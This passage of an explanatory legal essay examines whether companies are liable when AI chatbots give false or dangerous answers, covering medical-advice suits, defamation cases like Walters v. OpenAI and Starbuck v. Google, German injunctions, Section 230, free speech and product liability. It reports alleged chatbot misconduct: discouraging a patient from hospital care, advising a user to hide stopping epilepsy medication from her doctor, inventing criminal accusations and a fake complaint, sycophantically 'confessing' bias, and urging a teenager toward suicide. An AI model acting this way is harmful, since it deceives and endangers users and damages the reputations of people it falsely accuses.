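| Distress alone | Carelessness is seldom enough, unless she was in physical danger or the company owed her a special duty | She spends a week afraid of having a stroke |
| A changed belief | No compensation | She no longer trusts her doctor |

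Courts are wary of claims for financial and emotional losses because such losses spread easily and distress is hard to verify. Tort law doesn't treat a changed political opinion as an injury at all. Participants in the openly persuasive conversations that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested would have had no injury to sue over even if every sentence had been false. Burtell and Woodside's prediction about liability can therefore hold only for falsehoods that lead to bodily or financial harm. Voters misled by a company's chatbot would have no viable tort claim against the company, even if there were millions of them and the effect was large.

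### The medical-advice suits

A chatbot's falsehoods most readily cause the kind of harm that courts compensate when it gives medical advice, and several families and patients sued OpenAI over such advice in 2026. As of early December, there was no public report of a ruling on the allegations in either of the two cases below.

The pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July. According to the complaint from Tech Justice Law, which represents him, ChatGPT advised Winters to consult a healthcare provider when he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024. By February 2025, it was interpreting his prostate test results without that advice, and the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. It later diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly told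 him to stay in his recliner and said his dizzy spells would become serious only after at least eight to ten more.

On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier, according to the complaint, ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors said that his immobility had probably caused the clots. He therefore alleges both that ChatGPT delayed his treatment and that its advice to rest helped cause the clots.

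The two sides will probably dispute reliance. Quartz (2026) reports that members of his church had urged him to go to hospital. ChatGPT replied that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand his recovery at home. OpenAI could argue that he ignored better advice, while his lawyers can argue that the chatbot talked him out of it. An OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and pointed to the relevant terms of service.

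None of Winters's eight claims is titled fraud or negligent misrepresentation. Most allege negligence or a defective product. Fraud appears only within a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires him to show that OpenAI's practices were likely to deceive reasonable consumers, but not that any employee knew a particular answer was false. Under that claim he seeks only restitution and court-ordered changes, so any damages would have to come from the other claims.

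To get around the problem of knowledge, his lawyers also argue that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence, and that under California law, breaking a statute meant to protect patients creates a presumption of carelessness. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken proper care. One of the two statutes they cite forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is providing their advice. It took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after the embolism, so OpenAI will probably object that it does not apply. The other, a general ban on unlicensed medical practice, is older, but a court would have to accept that a company practises medicine when its chatbot answers questions.

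Bowen Wan's parents brought a similar case in the same court on 27 October. Wan was 31 and took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she had learned that Amazon was eliminating her job, and she worried the drug affected her speech in interviews. The complaint alleges that in January 2026, ChatGPT gave her a plan to taper off the drug over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test to measure the drug. She died in February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents allege that stopping the drug contributed. OpenAI's spokesperson called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

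It is hard to say which statement in this account was false. The US drug regulator's label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer than that. Her parents' strongest allegations are that ChatGPT helped her stop a drug she needed and encouraged her to hide this from the one person who might have intervened. A court could treat that as negligence or a product defect. But advice to keep a secret is persuasion that contains no false statement, so neither fraud nor negligent misrepresentation covers it.

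## Can a person sue over a falsehood an AI system told about them?

A chatbot can also harm somebody who has never used it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tells a shopper that a local doctor lost her licence for selling prescriptions, and the doctor may lose patients as a result. She can sue for defamation, and she doesn't have to show that she relied on the statement or that it was reasonable to believe. In the United States, however, she has to show that the company was at fault, and none of the best-known American cases had produced an award of damages by early December 2026. Two German courts have ordered AI companies to stop repeating falsehoods, and such orders are easier to obtain than damages.

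### Fault without an author

Defamation requires a false statement of fact about the claimant that reaches someone else, fault by the defendant, and harm to the claimant's reputation. A private message to a single reader is enough to meet the requirement of reaching someone else, which lawyers call publication. Many states presume harm for some accusations, such as a serious crime, under a rule known as defamation per se.

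The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. Recklessness requires that the defendant had serious doubts and made the statement anyway, so careless checking isn't enough. The US Supreme Court created the actual malice standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), so that fear of lawsuits would not silence criticism of powerful people, and later extended it to public figures. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that the claimant also needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

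In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court explained that the claimant must prove actual malice by the individuals responsible for the publication, not just by the organisation as a whole. Someone suing a newspaper can look for evidence of this in the reporter's notes and the editor's emails. A chatbot's sentence has no reporter or editor, so claimants face the same gap that defeats most fraud claims. The engineers know that the model makes mistakes, but only in the general way that a newspaper editor knows some of next year's articles will contain errors.

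An invented source is also weaker evidence of actual malice when a language model wrote the statement. Courts can treat an invented source as a sign of actual malice because a journalist who invents one knows it. But a language model produces invented sources the same way it produces the rest of its text, so the invention isn't evidence of what anyone at the company knew. An earlier complaint about the particular falsehood is usually better evidence, as it is in a fraud claim.

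### The radio host and the invented lawsuit

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first lawsuit against an AI developer over an accusation its system had invented. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and campaigns for gun rights. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand, was reporting on a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately, and then gave it a link to the full document. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet, but after two more attempts it produced a summary anyway.

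The summary described a lawsuit that did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reproduces a version in which the foundation's founder was suing Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF". The summary also described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, posts he had never held. When Riehl asked for the passage about Walters and then for the entire complaint, ChatGPT made up both, and the complaint had a wrong case number. Riehl checked with the founder, who confirmed that the accusations were false. Within 90 minutes Riehl knew that ChatGPT had invented them, and he never published them.

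Judge Tracie Cason allowed Walters's case to go to discovery but granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. Walters lost on three separate grounds.

Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as a statement of actual fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he did not believe this one.

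Walters also failed to prove even negligence, the lesser kind of fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would invent things. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, not negligence, because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce such errors were industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, since his programme reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

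The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss and was not seeking compensation for one. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not rely on presumed harm because he had admitted there was none.

The facts were so favourable to OpenAI that the ruling is a poor guide to stronger cases. A post on Eric Goldman's blog points out that no lawsuit of this type can succeed if general warnings are always enough, and that a test based on industry practice suits OpenAI, which is big enough to set the practice. AEI defends the outcome as good policy because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what a chatbot produces. That argument is persuasive about Riehl, a professional who did verify the output, but less so about the person the chatbot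 accuses, who never sees the warning and cannot make anyone else heed it.

### A chatbot that accused its maker

Unlike Walters, Robby Starbuck had a record of complaints to the company and chatbot output that appeared to admit fault. He sued Google in October 2025, after settling a similar suit against Meta. According to his complaint, he learned in December 2023 that Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and he publicly asked Google and its chief executive to correct this. An employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned.

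The dispute began with Bard, but the 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into its newer Gemini system. He alleges that Google's AI falsely stated that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. He also alleges that it falsely stated on four separate days that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not claim that any of this is true.

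Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Adams rejected all three arguments. Delaware's rules made this easier, because they let a claim proceed if success is possible, while federal courts require the claim to be plausible. Google did not rely on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that this law doesn't protect AI-generated content.

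Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified anyone who had read the statements. He alleged that two people had approached him about things they had read, and Adams accepted this for the time being. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that Google would eventually need their names and have to question them. Walters had lost partly because the only person who read the output did not believe it, but Adams noted that Delaware law does not require proof of belief. She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what they said and which users saw them. She found that Starbuck's description of fears for his family's safety, amid death threats, was enough to allege damage.

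His best evidence of actual malice is probably two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements appeared on 14 August. Adams had not seen the letters, but she reasoned that they might have identified these same falsehoods, and that the people who could have corrected the system might have read the letters and done nothing. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to the people responsible for the output. Adams remarked that running such a system is "certainly a team effort" and left that question for discovery.

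The letters may still not cover every statement. According to AEI, Cason required proof that OpenAI knew the specific output was probably false, not just that its model might make mistakes. If other courts agree, a letter about the January 6 claim would help Starbuck when the chatbot repeated that claim, but not when it invented an accusation about a shooting, because the developer could still be unaware of the new accusation.

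The alleged confession would avoid this difficulty if it were accurate, because it would show that the falsehoods were intentional and so prove actual malice. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage the reputations of people Google's executives disagree with politically. He also says it told him that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Adams did not find that the confession was accurate. She held only that the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it truthfully, and that she could not assume otherwise before discovery.

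Google replied that Starbuck wants the court to believe the chatbot about Google but not about him. It also suggested that his prompts had manipulated the system into incriminating Google. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because an unreliable source can still be right about some things. A better reason to doubt the chatbot's statements about Google is that a model answers questions about its own design as it answers any others, by predicting likely words. Its training text probably includes many public accusations that Google is biased against conservatives, and a sycophantic model tends to agree with a user who believes them. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to its developer's plans or to other people's conversations, so the precise number of users it gave is probably made up too.

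At trial, Starbuck would therefore need independent evidence, such as training instructions or internal emails. The confession helped him reach discovery, where he can look for that evidence. Adams also relied on the letters and the earlier complaints, so her ruling doesn't mean that a confession alone is enough to reach discovery. That would be worrying, since many people could coax a confession out of a chatbot.

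### Customers who cancelled

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a case with fewer of these weaknesses. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that clients cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though the state had never sued it. The claim appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and the search box suggested a settlement when people typed the company's name. Executives tried to correct this with Google's own tools but failed.

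One customer raised the accusations in March 2025. According to the complaint, the chief executive explained that they were false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. If it is not a public figure, it would probably have to prove only carelessness. Unlike Walters, it can also point to readers who seem to have believed the accusations. It still needs evidence of how a careful company would have prevented the error, which Walters failed to provide.

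Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will have to show how much of this came from the AI Overviews rather than from ordinary changes in business. So far, the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had missed the 30-day deadline and returned the case to Minnesota's state courts. As of early December 2026, no later ruling had been publicly reported, including any decision on liability.

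A federal judge in Illinois allowed part of another suit over AI Overviews to proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says he is a former FBI operative. He alleges that Google described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. In January, apparently in the same case, Google had argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, as Law360's *Google* (2026) reported. German judges considered a very similar argument a few months later.

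### Google's own words in Munich

Two Munich publishers complained about Google search results from January 2026. When someone typed the name of one publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Ja" ("yes") and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google's system had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a warning from a law firm, was not about the publishers.

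LG München I decided the case on 28 May 2026. German law gives search engines some protection because they mostly point to other people's content, so they normally have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, but the court held that the AI Overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

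The court also explained why the usual reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. People need search engines to use the internet sensibly, but they can manage without AI summaries. A search engine can't investigate every page it finds, but Google could have compared its own summary with the pages it was based on. Applying the protection could also have left the publishers without a remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations, and Google could have ignored any violation that was not obvious.

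Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is responsible for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it by further research. German courts already apply this principle to front-page headlines that make sense by themselves, since many people read no further. The overview was also complete in itself and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

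The publishers obtained a provisional injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected two of their requests. One concerned an alleged partnership with a debt collector. The court did not consider this allegation damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other concerned a statement that did not appear in either overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs but no damages, because the publishers had not asked for any in these proceedings. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal ruling had been publicly reported as of early December.

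Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), had granted a similar injunction against xAI, Grok's developer, on 23 September 2025. Grok's X account had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning association, received government money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that its AI stops making this claim. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court accepted the case, although xAI is American, because the post was in German and aimed at German users.

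### Why the German claimants did better

The facts explain some of the difference. Google's overview confidently answered yes to a question about scams, while ChatGPT had given Riehl several reasons to be suspicious. But differences in the law probably matter more.

A German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault, so the Munich judges did not have to ask what anyone at Google knew. But German courts generally have to find intent or carelessness before awarding damages. If the publishers had sought compensation for lost sales, they would have faced some of the questions on which Walters lost.

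The publishers obtained their injunction less than four months after their lawyers first wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. American courts rarely grant such quick orders, because they regard forbidding speech before a trial has established that it is defamatory as a form of censorship. Wolf River may therefore have to wait until its lawsuit ends before a court orders Google to stop anything.

The two constitutions explain much of this. The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, which protects free speech, so no state can lower the standard. The German constitution protects both free expression and reputation, so courts weigh one against the other. LG München I gave Google's interests little weight because an algorithm had generated the text. The court regarded the overview mainly as part of Google's business, not as an expression of anyone's convictions.

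The burden of proof also differs. The Munich court expected Google to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and found complaints by unknown users on review sites insufficient. In the United States, claimants generally have to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false. This is easy when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, but harder when it makes a vague accusation about how a business treats its customers.

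Walters might have obtained an injunction in Munich, where he would not have needed to prove fault or financial loss, but it would have helped him little because the only known reader had already rejected the accusation. The publishers could easily have lost in Georgia unless they found customers who had left because of the overview and an expert who could explain how Google should have prevented the error.

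### Correcting a falsehood after a complaint

Complaints matter in both countries. In the United States, a complaint can make a company aware of a mistake that nobody foresaw. The Munich court considered whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

Google replied on the day of the first letter that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and told them to use an online form, which they did. On 10 February, the same search still produced a similar overview, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and even advised readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this left nothing to forbid. The court disagreed, because Google's algorithms might produce the accusations again and the company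 had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, that they wouldn't.

That promise is harder for an AI company to make than for a newspaper. A newspaper can delete a sentence from its website, but a model may repeat the accusation in different words. The company can block particular claims about a person, stop the system from discussing that person at all, or have it compare each draft with its sources. Blocking particular claims may miss a new version of the accusation, and refusing to discuss the person also suppresses true information. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding rule that required Starbuck to explain this in his complaint, but a jury may well want an explanation.

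According to Bot Mutiny, Keene's amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that AI Overviews kept producing false claims about him until at least late September, long after he had told Google that they were wrong. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to call the later statements unforeseeable accidents.

Victims can sue only if they find out about the falsehood. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that Campact learned of Grok's statement because the conversation was public on X. Wolf River's customers told the company why they were leaving. Victims usually have no such way to learn what a chatbot said in a private conversation. The doctor whom the pharmacy's assistant accused of selling prescriptions, for example, might notice only that fewer patients were calling.

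## Is a chatbot's output protected speech or a product that can be defective?

A user who can prove that a chatbot's words caused harm may still lose, because some defences do not depend on how careful the company was. The company can argue that Section 230 shields it, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, or that words are not a product and so cannot be a defective one. Section 230 is a poor fit for generated text. The other two defences are stronger, and as of early December 2026 no appeal court had been publicly reported to have ruled on either in a chatbot case. In the leading trial court decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge let most claims go ahead, including product claims about the app's design. Such design claims are weakest when all the harm comes from a single false sentence.

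### Section 230 and other people's words

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when websites mostly displayed messages that other people had written. Its key sentence, which Reason quotes, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Suppose a customer's review on a pharmacy's website wrongly states that a cold remedy is safe for people with high blood pressure. A shopper who falls ill may be able to sue the reviewer, but she can't hold the pharmacy liable for publishing the review.

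According to Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a company seeking this protection must show that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that somebody else provided that information. Chatbot companies have trouble with the last requirement because, as Volokh (2024) points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. If the pharmacy's assistant copies the customer's review word for word, the pharmacy can argue that the words are still the customer's, but no customer wrote an answer that the assistant composes itself after processing a thousand reviews.

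A company could argue that a language model only remixes its training text, which other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail when the claimant can prove that the chatbot made up the falsehood, as ChatGPT did when it invented a lawsuit about Mark Walters. Volokh adds that human authors also arrange words they found elsewhere. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot repeats a false claim from a website, but chatbots usually rewrite what they repeat.

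Companies have rarely used Section 230 as a defence. Character.AI did not raise it against Megan Garcia, which a lawyer told Fortune (2025) was "kind of a recognition" that it probably wouldn't work. Google did not raise it against Robby Starbuck either. The defence also creates a tactical problem, because a company can hardly argue both that somebody else provided the output and that the output is its own protected speech. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that a federal appeal court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. Other appeal courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

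The clearest ruling on generative AI came in March 2026, when a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over scammers' adverts on Facebook, because Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to write the adverts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the ruling unprecedented, since the judge accepted that text the advertiser never asked for could be Meta's own creation. The same defence succeeded that month in *Suddeth*, where the claimants complained about how Meta's algorithms amplified content. Eric Goldman's blog (2026) reports that the court later dismissed *Bouck* anyway because federal securities law overrode the claims.

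Even where Section 230 applies, it may now save companies less money. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, held that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Companies can still ask for dismissal, but they will probably find it harder to appeal before trial if a judge refuses. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the decision, arguing that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible.

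### The right to speak and the right to listen

A chatbot company can use the First Amendment as a defence when a user sues it, even though the amendment restricts only the government. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a court exercises state power when it makes somebody pay damages for speech. The company can rely on either its own right to speak or its users' right to receive information.

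A developer that claims its own free-speech right compares itself to a newspaper. Volokh argues that a developer shapes its model's answers by choosing training data, adjusting the model and building in safeguards, much as a publisher shapes a paper by hiring reporters and setting an editorial line. The comparison is weakest for individual sentences, because nobody at the company chooses or reads what the chatbot tells a particular user. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Three other justices raised similar doubts.

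The users' right avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a speaker with rights. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It was doubtful that the foreign governments that sent it had free speech rights, but the Americans who wanted to read it could sue. Dobson Santiago makes the same point about a federal appeals court that refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. The court did not decide whether people who wanted to hear the cat had a right to do so.

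Volokh considers the users' right the strongest reason for protection. If AI output were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the government or discuss abortion, and users would have no First Amendment objection. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free speech organisation, made the same point in a brief in the Garcia case, warning that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Clay Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (AEI, 2025) cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that video games are speech because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue. The Court was not persuaded by the objection that games are interactive. A chatbot that plays a character in a story seems to fit this description easily.

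In practice, broad liability could also deprive many users of good answers because a few had received bad ones. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, points out that a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, while an AI developer can't check every answer before a user sees it. A developer facing broad liability might therefore block whole subjects, including useful ones such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom.

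Lawyers for the families base their argument on how a chatbot produces text. Matthew Bergman, who represents several families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025) that the output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate any person's thoughts. Garcia's lawyers likewise argued that the First Amendment requires a human speaker, according to the Hoover Institution's discussion of the case. This is a good answer to a company that claims its own right to speak, but a poor one to a claim based on users' rights, because a reader can learn from a text regardless of what produced it.

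Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, raised a better objection in comments to Bloomberg Government, saying that calling something speech does not automatically protect it, because it may also be a threat, incitement or sexual exploitation. Some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Bergman similarly finds it repugnant that a child could have a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". On this view, a court can accept that chatbots produce speech and still hold a company liable for some of it.

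That seems the most defensible position, and courts already take it in defamation cases. The judges in the Walters and Starbuck cases applied ordinary defamation law, including the actual malice rule, without first deciding whether a machine can speak. The users' right is also an awkward defence when a user is the one suing. The shopper who asked whether a remedy was safe had no interest in a false answer, so the company has to rely on the interests of other users, who might lose access to true answers.

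The First Amendment defence is also weaker for some kinds of falsehood than for others. Volokh notes that advertising gets less protection than other speech, especially when it is false or misleading. A pharmacy chatbot's recommendation of the shop's own brand is close to advertising, but ChatGPT's answer to a question about chest pain usually isn't. No equally well-established exception covers careless mistakes in general health information.

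### The mushroom guide

The leading case on dangerous mistakes in general information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to believe were edible, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for strict product liability and negligence, and the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims.

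The court treated the paper and binding as a product but not the information printed on it. According to Tone's account, strict liability makes a car manufacturer pay for a faulty accelerator without proof of carelessness because buyers cannot inspect the part, while the manufacturer can prevent the fault or insure against it. Readers, by contrast, can judge ideas for themselves, and authors might not write about felling trees or keeping bees if they had to guarantee that nobody would be harmed. The negligence claim also failed, because the court refused to make publishers investigate the accuracy of their books.

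Judges have used similar reasoning to reject suits that blamed suicides on the game Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song. When a family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide, their lawyers tried to avoid these precedents by blaming the algorithm that recommended it. The court rejected that argument, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

*Winter* may fit chatbots less well than it fits books. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas a chatbot developer's own system composes the false answer. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. The court suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. An assistant that checks whether two drugs are safe together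 is arguably more like a chart than a book of ideas. A chatbot that discusses religion with a user and then interprets his blood tests is harder to classify.

The assumption that readers can protect themselves also looks weaker now. In the experiment with expert persuaders, participants could hardly tell which conversations contained more false claims. Volokh points out that OpenAI has promoted its models' high bar exam scores and accuracy on difficult problems, which encourages people to trust the answers. This weakens Tone's comparison of a chatbot's advice to a stranger's, which an adult can take or leave, because strangers don't usually promote their advice this way.

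### What the judge decided in Garcia

Claimants usually respond to *Winter* by suing over the software instead of its words. A Florida trial court accepted this approach in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), where a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any ideas the app expressed. Garcia's lawyers had to apply this reasoning to an app whose main function is conversation.

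Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app was rated for ages 12 and over and let users chat with characters that imitated celebrities, fictional people and therapists. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months and believed he was in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and his therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home" to her right away. The chatbot's reply urged him to do so, and he died by suicide moments later.

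Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in an order filed on 21 May 2025. On the First Amendment, she first agreed that Character Technologies, the company behind the app, could rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend its customers' rights.

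The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared the characters to those in video games, but Conway thought it had not explained how they were alike in the ways that mattered. She found Barrett's doubts in *Moody* more helpful, and wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot produced speech.

Conway left open whether AI output is speech, and the defendants could have raised the question again once there was evidence. Many people have nonetheless read her decision as a ruling that AI output is not speech. The headline of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) gives that impression, although the article itself describes the decision correctly. Conway noted that the chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, but, as FIRE points out, nobody had argued that it was.

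Her critics think she should have answered the question. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that stringing words together is the definition of speech. Calvert objects that Barrett was discussing platforms' editorial choices, while Garcia's case was about users' right to receive new text. Both criticisms are persuasive, but they don't show that Garcia should have lost, because even if a court accepts that the output is speech, it must still decide how far the First Amendment protects it.

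Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Courts don't generally treat ideas or words as products, she wrote, but Garcia had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that although the conversations may have harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of these alleged defects.

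She dismissed only one kind of claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact and the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself. The claims for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive business practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death survived. The negligence claim survived because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

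The deception claim comes closest to the problem of untruthful systems. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that others posed as licensed therapists. Conway accepted that Sewell had allegedly believed the characters were real, though the complaint did not specifically allege that he believed the therapists were licensed. Goldman's blog objects that a character's claim to be human is part of the fiction, not marketing. The objection is reasonable for adults who know they are playing a game, but Garcia alleged that her son was too young to understand that Daenerys wasn't real.

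Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Google had allegedly contributed technology to the model and helped build it into the app. A post on Goldman's blog warns that this could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies build with its models. If other courts agreed, the shopper could sue both the pharmacy and the developer of its assistant's model. But Conway relied on allegations of unusually close involvement, so the ruling may not apply to a developer that merely sells access to a standard model.

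In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). The parties settled in January 2026, so her order remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling that no appeals court reviewed.

### When one false sentence does the harm

Age checks and reporting buttons are fairly easy to separate from what a chatbot says. The shopper's case is harder. She is an adult, she asked one question, and the assistant told her that the remedy was safe for people with high blood pressure. She took it and had a stroke. Her lawyers would need to find a defect in the assistant, and they could describe it in several ways:

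| Alleged defect | What a fix would change | How much the claim depends on the words |
|---|---|---|
| The app doesn't check users' ages (from *Garcia*) | Who can use the app | Somewhat: nobody would sue over harmless conversations |
| The assistant sounds equally sure of everything | How it expresses doubt | Heavily: confidence is harmless when the answer is right |
| The assistant doesn't compare its answers with the drug's official label | How it produces answers | Heavily: the missing check matters only because the answer was wrong |
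| The assistant states that this remedy is safe | The answer itself | Entirely |

If a court applied the test from the Netflix case, whether there would be a claim without the content, the shopper would lose on every row. Even Garcia's complaint about age checks would fail that test. If the court instead followed Conway and asked whether a design defect had made the harmful words possible, the shopper could win on almost any row, because a different design could have prevented nearly any sentence. That approach would also undo most of *Winter*, since the mushroom guide's publisher could have used a better process for checking its books.

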